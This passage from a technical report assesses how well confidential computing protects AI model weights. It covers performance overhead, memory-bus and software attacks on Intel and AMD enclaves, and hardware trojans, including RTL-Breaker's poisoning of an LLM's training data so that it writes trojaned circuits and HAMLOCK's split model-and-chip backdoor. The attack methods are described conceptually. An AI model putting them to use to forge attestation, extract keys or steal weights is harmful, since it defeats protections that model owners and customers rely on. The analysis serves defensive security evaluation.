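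Models that span several servers are still a problem for confidential computing. Nvidia lists GPUDirect RDMA, which sends data between a GPU and a network card without going through the CPU, as incompatible with it. Data sent to a GPU in another server therefore has to pass through both servers' CPUs, using the slow staging buffers. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting slowdown. For a company running its largest models over many servers, this limitation may matter more than the published figures for a single server.

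### What the protection costs

On both Hopper and Blackwell, confidential computing slowed transfers between the CPU and GPU considerably but had little effect on work that stayed mostly on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran models on the same server with confidential computing on and off. The last row of the table shows Nvidia's own comparison, published in 2026. SGLang is open-source software for running language models.

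| Model | GPUs | Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 B200 | 16 to 64 | 34% to 39% | Unmodified SGLang |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 B200 | 32 | 1.2% (median), 6.5% (worst) | SGLang with fixes |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 4 B200 | 32 | 1.5% | 2,048-token answers |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200 | 32 | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions | 2,048-token answers |
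| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200 | 32 | 14.4% | 256-token answers |
| Qwen3.5-397B | B300, number not stated | 4 to 256 | 1.0% to 7.5% | SGLang with fixes |

Nvidia describes performance with confidential computing on as "nearly identical (up to 98%)", but in its tests with short prompts and 128 simultaneous requests, each GPU lost 7.5% of its throughput. Asad and Grunseid say their single runs vary by about 2 percentage points, so a 1-point difference between two of their results means little. Nvidia has an interest in reporting a small loss, but its results agree fairly well with theirs. A well-configured service usually loses less than 8% of its throughput, and one with unsuitable software can lose more than a third.

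Protection slows training more because the GPUs exchange data constantly. On eight B200s, each training step of a model with 41 billion parameters took 13% longer with protection on. With FP8, a more compact number format, the slowdown was 24%. Asad and Grunseid found no increase in power use, and the protection takes up only 700 megabytes of a GPU's 183 gigabytes of memory.

### Why small batches and CPU traffic suffer most

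A language model produces one token at a time for each request, and producing it can take hundreds of small programs on the GPU. The CPU normally has to start each one. Without protection, a start took 3.45 microseconds in Asad and Grunseid's test. With protection it took 15.7 because each command crosses the encrypted channel to the GSP. The added time for a step that produces one token per request is therefore roughly

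c = n × 12 microseconds

where n is the number of starts. In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters served eight requests at once and needed about 185 starts per step, which gives an expected delay of 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds.

If a step takes time T without protection and protection adds a delay c, the share of throughput lost is c/(T + c). In that test, T was 4.51 milliseconds, so the loss was 34%. A larger batch handles more requests with the same number of starts. If it raised T to 20 milliseconds, the same delay would reduce throughput by only 10%.

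Software can also reduce n. A CUDA graph records a sequence of GPU programs so that the CPU can start the whole sequence with one command. In an artificial test with 181 program starts per step, protection made the work take 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times with one.

The large losses in unmodified SGLang have another cause. After each step, the GPU sends the new tokens back to the CPU. Normally it starts the next step during the copy, but it has to wait when protection is on. For Qwen3-8B with 64 requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time with protection and 74% without it. One of the fixes in the table, moving the copy to a separate CPU thread, removes most of that waiting.

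With these software fixes, small batches no longer slow down the most. MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs had no measurable performance loss with one to eight requests and a 5.4% loss with 64 or 128. The remaining slowdown came from encrypted traffic between GPUs, which takes up a larger part of each step as the batch grows. This traffic also slows short answers proportionally more than long ones, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt and little for each new token. A long answer spreads the initial overhead over more tokens.

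The loss also depends on how the software splits a model. Tensor parallelism divides the calculations within each layer over several GPUs, which must then combine their results at every layer. MiniMax-M2.7, split partly in this way over four GPUs, lost 9.0% with prompts of about 4,000 tokens and 14.5% with 32,000. For Qwen3.5-397B on eight GPUs without tensor parallelism, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% as prompts lengthened over the same range. NVLink encryption reduced the bandwidth of direct copies between GPUs by 11% to 18%. For one common pattern of group communication, Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss, but the speeds they list show a drop from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, which is 16%.

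Transfers between the CPU and GPU slow down the most. The encryption for each GPU runs on a single CPU core, and adding threads does not speed it up. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second with protection in one test. In another they report 3.5, compared with 51.6 without protection, and they do not explain why the two protected results differ. Loading 150 gigabytes of weights onto one GPU would take about 3 seconds without protection and between 15 and 43 seconds with it. That delay hardly matters if the weights then stay on the GPU for days, but slow transfers matter a great deal if the model doesn't fit in the GPU's memory and the software keeps fetching parts of it from the CPU's memory.

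### Code inside the boundary

If the program that runs the model contains a backdoor, it can encrypt the weights with its own key and send them out over the network. The CPU and GPU protect this transfer like any other, and attestation does not prevent it if the program is on the owner's approved list. For example, if the owner had approved a software image containing the malicious torchtriton package, the package would have run inside the boundary.

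A flawed program can be almost as dangerous as a malicious one. If the software that receives users' requests mishandles an unusually long one, and an attacker uses the mistake to run code in the virtual machine, the attacker has access to the weights without breaking any encryption. Gu and colleagues point out that the virtual machine also has full control over the GPU's configuration, so taking it over undermines the GPU's protection too. Several known attacks on GPUs, including ones that spy on shared caches or inject code, need direct access to the same GPU as the victim. Confidential computing normally denies outsiders that access, but an intruder in the virtual machine would have it.

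The owner can reduce this risk by keeping the approved program small, removing remote login and limiting where the program may send data. Software inside the boundary must enforce the limit on destinations, because the operator controls the network outside. Limiting the rate of outgoing data is especially useful for large models. At 1 megabyte per second, stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days. These precautions make theft slower and easier to notice, but the owner still has to trust the people who wrote and reviewed the code.

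### Copying a model through its answers

A customer can also copy much of what a model does without ever seeing its weights. Consider a very simple model that multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W and returns

y = Wx

If x is (1, 0, 0, …), the answer is the first column of W. Moving the 1 to the second position returns the second column, and a customer who continues this way obtains every weight. Language models are much more complicated and usually return only text, so nobody can read off their weights so directly. But a customer can collect many questions and answers and train another model to give similar answers, a method called distillation.

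Encryption cannot stop a customer from using a model's answers to copy it, because the customer is supposed to read those answers. The risk is greater when the customer also owns the data center, since the customer can then send questions continuously without going through the model owner's service. A limit on the number of questions would have to be part of the attested program, where the operator cannot remove it. The operator could still reset a counter kept only in memory by restarting the virtual machine, so the model owner would need to store the count elsewhere, such as with the key broker.

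## Attacks on the processors and memory that confidential computing relies on

Even a GPU with no security flaws cannot keep model weights secret if the host CPU's security is broken. An attacker who breaks it could read the weights as they pass through the confidential virtual machine, or forge the CPU's attestation report so that the weights are sent to an unprotected machine.

### When the same data always looks the same

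Intel and AMD server CPUs encrypt what a confidential virtual machine writes to memory, but they do it deterministically. The same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext for as long as the key stays the same:

C = E(K, A, P)

K is the key, A is the physical address and P is the data. The link to the GPU is safer in this respect because AES-GCM uses a new IV for every message.

Suppose a program stores a yes-or-no answer at one address, with 0 for no and 1 for yes, and writes it four times. The ciphertexts here are made up and much shorter than real ones.

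| Data written | Deterministic encryption | Encryption with a fresh number each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7A | 7A |
| 1 | C4 | 19 |
| 1 | C4 | E0 |
| 0 | 7A | 53 |

An observer without the key can see from the middle column that the second and third answers are the same and that the fourth matches the first. If the program always starts with 0, the observer can work out all four answers.

Signing keys can leak the same way. To make an elliptic-curve signature, a program often cuts the secret number k into short pieces and looks each one up in a table. With two-bit pieces, the table has four entries. An attacker who learns what each entry looks like when encrypted can recognize it when the program uses it. If the program uses entries 2, 1 and 3, the pieces are 10, 01 and 11, so k is 100111 in binary, or 39. A single signature then gives away the private key d:

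d = (s·k − h)/r mod n

Here r and s make up the signature, h is the hash of the message, and n is a public constant.

Intel's older Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which isolate part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine, originally used fresh numbers. The processor has to store those numbers, and *Obelix* (2025), a paper on hiding such leaks, explains that this does not scale to virtual machines with many gigabytes of memory. For example, storing an 8-byte number for every 64-byte block would take an eighth as much space as the data.

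The hypervisor on AMD's SEV-SNP could read the encrypted memory, as Wilke notes in a dissertation, so an attacker could exploit the leaked ciphertext with software alone. In 2024, an attack called HyperTheft used leaks of this kind to extract model weights. AMD has since added a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted memory but does not stop a device attached to the memory from doing so.

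### Four attacks with a bus probe

A bus probe is a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and records or alters the traffic. Researchers call it an interposer, which is also the name of an unrelated layer inside an accelerator's package. Installing a probe requires opening the server.

| Attack | Disclosed | Memory | Equipment cost | What the probe does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
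| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Makes two addresses lead to the same memory cells |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Makes the memory discard chosen writes |

DDR5 is the memory in current servers, and DDR4 is the generation before it.

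In the WireTap attack, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built a dictionary of encrypted blocks and their likely contents, and used it to recover a key that signs SGX attestations. The attack took under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain project, and received a secret reserved for trusted machines.

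Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, lets an attacker reach a protected block of memory through a second address that the attacker is allowed to use. The same team's BadRAM attack did this to AMD processors in 2024 with $10 of equipment, SecurityWeek reported, and the chipmakers responded with software fixes. Battering RAM's probe gets past a check that looks for duplicate addresses only at start-up. KU Leuven says the probe works on both Intel and AMD servers and leaves no trace.

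Battering RAM is cheaper than WireTap and can change data as well as expose it. Intel acknowledges that attackers can use either method against SGX attestation keys. A stolen attestation key is especially valuable because the thief can keep forging reports after removing the probe.

### TEE.fail and the unprotected GPU

Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended WireTap's method to DDR5 and Intel TDX in *TEE.fail*. They recorded memory traffic for under $1,000 using second-hand equipment, compared with around $170,000 estimated in earlier work, and say a hobbyist could do the same. Their probe could monitor only one of at least 16 memory channels, so they used their control of the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel.

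The researchers mainly targeted a small Intel-signed program that certifies the attestation keys on each machine and that both SGX and TDX depend on. On a fifth-generation Xeon server that Intel's checks rated fully up to date, they recovered the program's private key by observing a single signing operation. They then used it to certify their own attestation keys. With these keys, they could sign a report about any software, including software running with no protection.

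The researchers then presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, which required no flaw in the GPU. Software in the confidential virtual machine is supposed to confirm that the attested GPU is the one it is using, but the forged CPU report made an unprotected virtual machine appear protected. The researchers tested the attack on a tool for running data-analysis notebooks and a front end for a language model, both built with a toolkit from Phala Network. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while their work ran outside any TEE.

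The researchers did not use this to steal a company's model weights, but a key broker that accepts the same two reports could not detect the deception and would encrypt the decryption key so that the attacker's machine could read it. Sending the key directly to the GPU would probably help only a little, because the virtual machine controls what the GPU runs and could have it copy the weights out.

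The researchers recovered a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran in a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors with ciphertext hiding turned on. OpenSSL's signing code is written to take the same time whatever the key, which protects against timing attacks but not against an attacker who can recognize encrypted values.

### DDRop and stale data

Unlike a recording probe, which only copies information, the DDRop probe changes what the processor reads, and encryption does not prevent this. Suppose a memory cell holds an encrypted 7 and the CPU overwrites it with 0. If the memory discards that write, the next read returns the encrypted 7, which decrypts correctly, so the CPU treats it as the current value. The CPU has no guarantee of freshness, meaning that the data it reads is the latest it wrote.

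Asad and Grunseid, whose benchmarks measured the overhead of Nvidia's protection, state that TDX hardware detects replayed memory. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) showed in *DDRop* that it does not. Their probe runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install, and the rest of the attack happens in software. They targeted the tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can reach. They made the memory discard writes that should have cleared a new table, so their own entries stayed in it and their virtual machine could reach any address in the server.

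The researchers used this access in two ways:

- They switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt. The host could then copy its memory unencrypted and put everything back, and the victim's attestation stayed the same.
- They started a virtual machine of their own and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate one. The CPU then signed a valid report containing the false measurement.

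For model weights, the second use is more worrying. The attacker can start a program with a backdoor, make it look like the program on the owner's approved list, and wait for the broker to send the key. The attacker doesn't need a stolen signing key. This attack also works in TDX's stronger optional mode, called cryptographic integrity, while the debug attack works only in the default mode. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

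### Attacks that need only software

Whoever controls the host can attack some processors without opening the server. Most of the flaws that researchers published in 2026 concern AMD.

| Attack on AMD SEV-SNP | Published in 2026 | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January | Run code inside a confidential virtual machine |
| Fabricked | April | Read and change a virtual machine's memory, and forge its attestation |
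| BadFuse | May | Copy the secret behind a chip's attestation keys |
| Skyfall | November | Read data inside a virtual machine |
| Mior | November | Read and change a virtual machine's memory, and forge its attestation |

The Hacker News (2026) reports that StackWarp affects every generation of AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. It alters the stack pointer, which a program uses to find its working data and the code to run next. Fabricked works during start-up, when the processor sets up the internal connections that carry memory traffic. Tom's Hardware reports that this attack succeeded every time.

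An update can fix flaws like these, but it may take months to reach a data center. AMD's fixes for Mior and Skyfall are dated August 12. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Customers then have to get the update from their server's maker. In the meantime, the owner of the weights can refuse to send them to any CPU whose attestation shows old firmware.

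The BadFuse attack undermines that precaution. AMD derives a chip's attestation key from a secret seed and the firmware version, much as DICE does, so that old firmware cannot use the new version's key. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes running custom code on the security processor of an EPYC Milan (third-generation EPYC) chip and extracting the seed. Anyone with the seed can calculate the chip's key for every firmware version, including ones AMD has not yet released. An update could block this method of extraction, but it would not protect a chip whose seed had already been stolen.

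The host of a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX cannot read the machine's memory, but it can see which parts the machine uses and when. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) built a tool called TDXRay to record these patterns, and they list private AI inference among the uses of TDX at risk. Intel's response, *TDXRay* (2026), advises programmers to write software whose memory use does not depend on secrets. A language model reads most of its weights regardless of their values, so the patterns probably reveal more about users' requests than about the weights.

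Direct attacks on GPUs have so far involved workstation cards. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same memory cells so often that bits change in neighboring cells. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that researchers used this method on Nvidia's RTX A6000 and RTX 3060 to reach both GPU and CPU memory. Error-correcting memory slowed the attack, but in August a newer attack called GPUThor defeated that protection on the A6000. These cards use GDDR6 memory, while data center GPUs such as the H100 and B200 use HBM, and the tests did not involve Nvidia's confidential mode. Based on the published attacks, an attacker therefore has better reason to start with the CPU.

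### Whose job is physical security?

AMD does not plan to fix TEE.fail, and explains in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and SC Media reports that both companies repeated it for DDRop. The position partly reflects what they can repair, since Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change how its existing processors encrypt memory.

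The chipmakers design these systems for data centers and leave physical security to the operator. Chuang and colleagues point out that many customers use the systems specifically to avoid trusting the operator. In a test, the researchers attacked BuilderNet, a blockchain service that Flashbots develops. Flashbots replied that they had broken a laboratory copy and that the attack did not contradict its existing threat model. This defense is reasonable if the people who can open the real servers are trustworthy, but the hardware does not establish that they are.

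Nvidia's policy on physical attacks differs from Intel's and AMD's. Nvidia says its system withstands a bus probe on the link between the CPU and GPU. But someone with enough access to attach a probe there could attach it to the CPU's memory instead, where Intel and AMD promise no protection. A customer who reads only Nvidia's white paper could easily overestimate how well the whole server resists physical attack.

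Whether the exclusion is acceptable depends on who has the server. A buyer who runs models in its own guarded building decides who may open the machines. Confidential computing still helps protect that buyer against an intruder who breaks in over the network and takes over the hypervisor, provided the firmware is current. The remaining physical risks are a dishonest technician and a server tampered with before delivery.

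For a company that sends its model weights to another company's data center, the exclusion of physical attacks removes most of the benefit of confidential computing. The operator owns the server, can work on it undisturbed and already controls its software. The equipment for an attack costs between about $50 and $1,000, a tiny fraction of what the weights are worth. Confidential computing still protects the weights from outsiders and from employees who cannot reach the hardware. The company has to rely mainly on a contract and the operator's reputation for protection against the operator.

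Large cloud providers fall between these cases because they guard their buildings well and have a lot to lose if they are caught. However, De Meulemeester and colleagues note that a government could compel physical access.

### A probe fitted before delivery

De Meulemeester and colleagues also list supply-chain tampering as a way to install a probe. Workers who assemble servers already install the memory modules, so one of them could add a probe or use a doctored module without appearing to do anything unusual. Someone at a warehouse or repair center would have to open the case, but the installation for DDRop takes only minutes.

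In addition to the planted device, DDRop requires control of the server's hypervisor and start-up firmware. An attacker who fits a probe in the factory would still have to gain that control after delivery, perhaps through one of the BMC flaws described earlier. A dishonest data center operator already controls both and would not need help from the factory.

A recording probe such as TEE.fail's is bulkier, and the researchers had to slow the memory down to use it. It would be easy to notice in a running data center. But an attacker with a few hours alone with a server in transit could start it, copy its attestation key and remove the probe. Even a careful inspection by the buyer would then find nothing, and the attacker could use the key elsewhere to impersonate that server. The researchers carried out these attacks in laboratories and raise the supply chain as a possible route, so their work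 provides no evidence of how often supply chain attacks of this kind happen.

Buyers can check or replace the CPU's memory more easily than most other parts. Its modules are usually removable, so a buyer can look underneath them, compare them with the manufacturer's photographs or replace them with modules from another supplier. Buyers cannot check the HBM sealed inside an accelerator in these ways.

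### What would stop these attacks

Better memory encryption is the most complete defense. Encrypting each write with a fresh number would prevent the matching that WireTap and TEE.fail depend on. An integrity tag, like the one on messages to the GPU, would expose altered data. TDX's cryptographic integrity mode uses a 28-bit tag, so a random forgery has about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing. The mode also makes Battering RAM's method much harder, because that probe can replay the data but not the bits that store the tag.

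But an old block with its old tag still passes the check, which is why DDRop can forge measurements even in this mode. To prevent that, the CPU also has to track which version of each block is the latest. It could arrange the version numbers in a tree of hashes and keep only the top value inside the chip, but this would add memory traffic. Chuang and colleagues say that doing this for a server's full memory needs more research. It would also require new processors, so it cannot protect servers already in use.

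Revoking a stolen key helps if someone notices the theft, but a recording probe leaves no sign of it. Revocation also removes only one machine's identity, so an operator who owns a thousand servers of the same model could attack another one.

Other proposals try to establish where the server is. Ordinary attestation identifies the software and the chip but not their location. Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, showed that this gap can matter even without a probe. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that his team tested seven ways to tie an attestation to an encrypted connection. With all seven, an attacker could let a client verify a legitimate server and then divert the client's data to a compromised one. Checking a certificate fingerprint in the attestation, as Secret Network Foundation describes, may therefore protect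 less than it appears to.

One remedy is a list of processors known to be in secure places. Chuang and colleagues say several blockchain projects are adopting such lists, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organizations endorse machines they vouch for. A key stolen from a processor that is not on the list would then be useless. The people who keep the list have to verify where each machine is, but some have apparently accepted locations without checking them. In a public discussion of one such list, a user reported that a participant had been surprised to find that it included hardware he hosted in his garage.

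Even an accurate list does not help if someone copied a processor's key before the machine reached its guarded site, because the thief could use the key to impersonate that processor from anywhere. A list that begins when a server is installed therefore needs either a record of who handled the server earlier or a new attestation key that no one can derive from the old one.

*TEE Anchor* points out that an attacker must reach the machine to fit a probe, so guarded sites resist these attacks better. Physical security works with existing processors, and the owner of the model weights can require locked racks, cameras and two people present whenever someone opens a server. The owner must then trust whoever employs the guards, which for a rented server is usually the operator that confidential computing was supposed to protect the weights from.

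## Tampering during chip design, fabrication and packaging

A root of trust checks firmware with circuits that calculate hashes and verify signatures, and it uses other circuits to store keys and sign the attestation. No part of the chip independently checks these circuits, so anyone who alters them before the chip leaves the factory can make every later check pass.

In secure boot, for example, software in the boot ROM checks an image's signature, and one of the processor's circuits holds the result as a 1 if the signature is valid or a 0 if it isn't. If someone has changed that circuit so that it always gives 1, the chip will start any image. A similar change could falsify the attestation report.

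Adding a circuit to detect trojans helps little, because the same factory makes the detector and an attacker could alter it too. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues raise this objection to proposals for built-in detectors in *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014). A trojan can also be in a part of the chip that the root of trust never checks, such as a GPU's multipliers.

The argument applies only to checks that a chip performs on itself. A buyer can still run the same calculation on a chip from another factory, or cut open a sample and compare its circuits with the design.

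### A random-number generator with a hidden weakness

A hardware trojan has an effect and usually a trigger, which keeps the effect off until a chosen event. A trojan without a trigger is always active, so its effect has to escape notice. Becker and colleagues designed an always-active trojan for a random-number generator derived from the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors.

Chipmakers dope silicon, which means they add traces of other elements so that a region conducts by positive or negative charges. Becker and colleagues reversed the doping in parts of selected transistors, without adding transistors or changing the wiring. This permanently connects a circuit's output to the power supply or to ground, so the output stays the same whatever the input.

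The generator produces each 128-bit number r by encryption:

r = AES(K, c)

AES is a standard encryption method. K and c are secret 128-bit values that the generator regularly refreshes from physical noise. The trojan makes all of K and all but n bits of c constant by altering the flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) that hold them. With n = 32, it makes 224 bits constant. This requires changing four of the 32 transistors in each bit's flip-flop, for a total of 896 transistors.

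The attacker knows the fixed bits and has to guess only the other 32, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities. At 100 million guesses a second, trying them all takes 43 seconds. Trying every output of an unaltered generator at that speed would take about 10²³ years.

AES scrambles its input so thoroughly that the numbers still look random, and with n = 32 they passed all of NIST's statistical tests. The generator also tests itself each time it powers up, by processing a known input and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the results with a stored value. An attacker can pass this test by simulating different choices of fixed bits until the checksum matches, which takes a few billion tries. The self-test still catches ordinary manufacturing defects, so its behavior gives no reason for suspicion.

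Intel left out the usual test ports because attackers could misuse them, so factory testers had to rely on the self-test. OpenTitan closes its debug access for the same reason. Both measures protect the finished chip's secrets but also make a trojan harder to find.

In a second design, Becker and colleagues altered two gates in an encryption circuit built to resist attacks based on power measurements. In a noise-free simulation, someone who knew about the change could recover the key from the circuit's power use, while the common attacks the researchers tried worked no better than before. They did not manufacture either trojan, so their results show that the method is plausible but not how reliably a real fab could carry it out.

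### A2 and its one-gate trigger

In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) put a trojan in the OR1200, a simple open-source processor, and had the chip manufactured using a 65-nanometer process. They wanted a trigger that ordinary software would almost never set off but an attacker could set off at will.

A digital trigger can do this by counting rare events, but the counter takes up space. When the researchers designed one for comparison, it needed 91 standard cells, the ready-made logic elements from which engineers assemble a chip. A2 stores the count as electric charge instead. Each time a chosen wire switches, a small capacitor shares its charge with a larger one, whose voltage rises by

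ΔV = C₁ × (V − V₀) / (C₁ + C₂)

C₁ and C₂ are the capacitances of the small and large capacitors, V is the supply voltage, and V₀ is the large capacitor's voltage before the step. Suppose the supply is 1 volt, the trigger's threshold is 0.7 volts, and the small capacitor has a tenth of the total capacitance. Ignoring leakage, the large capacitor's voltage climbs to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.27, and passes 0.7 on the twelfth switch, which fires the trigger. When the wire stops switching, the charge leaks away within microseconds and the count returns to zero.

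The trigger is connected to the wire that signals a division by zero. Normal programs rarely divide by zero many times in quick succession, but any program can do so on purpose. These repeated divisions activate the trigger, which changes the bit that records whether the current program has the operating system's privileges. The attacker's program then has full control of the processor.

The attack worked in all 10 chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five benchmark programs chosen for their variety never triggered it. The trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area and delayed the signal on the chosen wire by about 1.2 picoseconds, in a clock cycle of 4,000 picoseconds. A root of trust with such a trojan would start official firmware and report correct measurements both before and after the attack.

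Yang and colleagues had an advantage over a real saboteur because they had laid out the chip themselves and knew which wire was which. A fab employee would have to work this out from the layout. The researchers think standard design tools make that possible and a public specification makes it easier. OpenTitan's open design would therefore help a saboteur at the fab as well as honest reviewers.

The attacker also has to run a program on the chip. The researchers did not test less direct triggers, such as code in a web page. On a GPU that runs only one approved program, the attacker would need to find an input that makes that program switch the chosen wire often enough.

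### A malicious circuit block

A trojan in a licensed circuit block enters the chip's design before manufacturing. Becker and colleagues describe an early example, a processor that gave an attacker complete control after receiving one specially prepared network packet. Neither a root of trust nor a comparison of the finished chip with its design helps against such a trojan, because it is part of the official design.

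An advantage for the defender at this stage is that engineers can simulate the block and analyze its logic. But Islam, Tabassum and colleagues point out in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* that these methods scale poorly and generally cannot cover combinations of attacks.

Attackers can also tamper with a design through AI tools that write circuit descriptions. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) describes RTL-Breaker, a method in which an attacker plants examples in the public code used to train a model. When an engineer's request for a circuit later includes a trigger word such as "secure" or "robust", the model writes one with a trojan. The code is valid and can pass standard functional checks, so an honest engineer could insert the trojan unknowingly.

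### A changed mask

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) showed that a saboteur could defeat a processor's privilege check by swapping a few standard cells in the design files before the fab makes its masks. Each replacement cell gives the opposite output to the original. In Ibex, the processor core that OpenTitan uses, three swaps in a 65-nanometer layout, or two in a 28-nanometer one, made the check always pass. Any software could then read secret keys or bypass secure boot.

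The swaps need no new wiring, and one person with access to the files could make them. Dorschel and colleagues completed and simulated the layouts but did not manufacture the chips or carry out the attacks the trojan would allow.

Dorschel and colleagues' trojan has no trigger, so a test program would expose it by trying something forbidden and succeeding. A security chip should have to pass such a test before it ships. OpenTitan also runs two Ibex cores in lockstep, so a saboteur would probably have to alter both in the same way to avoid an alarm. A more practical trojan would need a trigger, which the researchers say takes many more cell swaps and more skill. They deliberately limited the attacker to swapping cells. A wholly malicious foundry could do almost anything to the silicon, and they see no practical defense against that.

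### An altered package

A packaging plant can add or replace a component beside the processor dies without altering the dies themselves. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) surveys how a malicious die could read its neighbors' traffic, impersonate one of them or change data on the way to memory.

In one attack, a malicious die monitors traffic to pick a memory address, then requests exclusive ownership of that address. This makes the other dies discard their copies of the data at that address. The malicious die collects their acknowledgments and writes its own data there, even though it is not authorized to use that memory. Every message follows the rules for sharing memory, so the system reports no fault.

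Williams and colleagues note two weaknesses in putting the root of trust on its own die. An untrusted factory may have altered that die too, and the die can act only on the traffic that reaches it. They propose putting monitors in the interposer. A trusted domestic fab could make the interposer with older, cheaper technology, and the dies on top would have to send all their traffic through it. On a 64-core processor design, one such monitor reduced performance by about 4% on average. Ordinary interposers contain only wiring, so the monitors would require a new kind.

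The survey mostly concerns future products that combine dies from many vendors. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all the dies in today's multi-die products come from one designer and one manufacturer. The HBM stacks are the main exception in a Blackwell GPU. Research on spying inside a package is also at an early stage. *Spying Across Chiplets* (2026) notes that earlier work had not explicitly demonstrated one die using side-channel measurements to spy on another in the same package.

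### Keys copied at provisioning

A worker who copies a chip's device secret during provisioning can impersonate the chip without altering any circuits. Anyone with the copied secret can calculate the chip's keys for any firmware version, as with the AMD seed that BadFuse extracts, and a key broker would accept an attestation signed with those keys. The broker's best chance of noticing is seeing the same chip identity in use at two data centers.

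If the chip generates its own secret, as OpenTitan's plan allows, the worker has nothing to copy. But the secret's security then depends on the chip's random-number generator. A trojan like Becker and colleagues', with n = 32, would leave at most 64 unknown bits in a 256-bit secret made from two of the generator's numbers, or only 32 if the generator took in no fresh noise between the two. The attacker could then try candidates until one produced the public key in the chip's certificate. If the factory also contributes random data, the attacker would need that too, and so would have to compromise both the fab and the provisioning plant.

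### Trojans designed for AI accelerators

*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) demonstrates an attack on the design software instead of the chip. FINN is an open-source tool that turns a trained neural network into a circuit for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a customer can configure after manufacture. The researchers modified FINN so that it added a counter to the network's last layer. From the fifth image onward, the circuit raised the score for the digit 3 so much that it always output 3. Accuracy at recognizing handwritten digits fell from 92.96% to 10.12%, about the same as guessing, while speed stayed close to normal and power use changed by less than a hundredth of a watt.

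FINN's own verification missed the trojan because it tests a single input and then resets the circuit, so the counter never reaches five. Running a few dozen test images in a row would reveal a problem, but the researchers say an attacker could choose a much longer delay.

*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes a trojan that has no counter and adds virtually no area. Since A + B equals B + A, a foundry or circuit-block supplier can swap the wires going into an adder without changing the sum. The swap changes which transistors spend the most time under electrical stress. With well-chosen swaps, some transistors wear out early and become too slow to finish within a clock cycle, which causes errors. In simulations of four years' use, accuracy fell on average by 51% for convolutional networks, which process images, and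 by 14% for transformers, the type of network behind language models. The chips would pass tests when new. However, attacks based on aging are hard to time, because it is hard to predict exactly when a chip will fail.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. The attacker adjusts the model so that up to three of its neurons give unusually high values when an image contains a certain mark, such as a small red square. A trojan in the chip detects these values and changes the model's answer. On its own, the model still classifies the image correctly, so scanning it for backdoors finds nothing. The attack succeeded every time on three image benchmarks and added as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use.

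This is one of the few trojans that the controls in this field would hinder, because the attacker has to alter the weights as well as the chip. An owner would block that part of the attack by delivering the weights encrypted and checking their hash before loading them. Amgain and colleagues also limit their claims to custom chips for small devices and exclude commercial GPUs. None of the three demonstrations involved a data center accelerator running a large language model, so their figures can't be used to predict the damage to one.

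### What a trojan could do to an AI cluster

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists corrupted models, backdoors and stolen information among the possible results of a trojan in a GPU or TPU. Confidential computing would hinder some of these more than others.

| Effect | Possible change to the GPU | How much encryption and isolation help |
|---|---|---|
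| Leaks keys | Random numbers that the attacker can guess | Encryption fails, but limits on who can record traffic still help |
| Opens protected memory | An access-control bit that the attacker can switch | Running only approved software makes the trigger harder to reach |
| Corrupts arithmetic | A multiplier that is sometimes wrong | Not at all |
| Stops working | A counter that disables the chip | Not at all, unless the trigger has to arrive over a network |

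A trojan can leak a key without adding any traffic for a network monitor to detect, by making the key easier to guess. In the Diffie-Hellman exchange between a GPU and its driver, the host receives gᵇ mod p but normally cannot work out the GPU's secret number b. If a trojan leaves only 32 unknown bits in b, the host can try up to 4.3 billion values until one produces the number it received. It can then calculate the shared secret and decrypt the weights on their way to the GPU.

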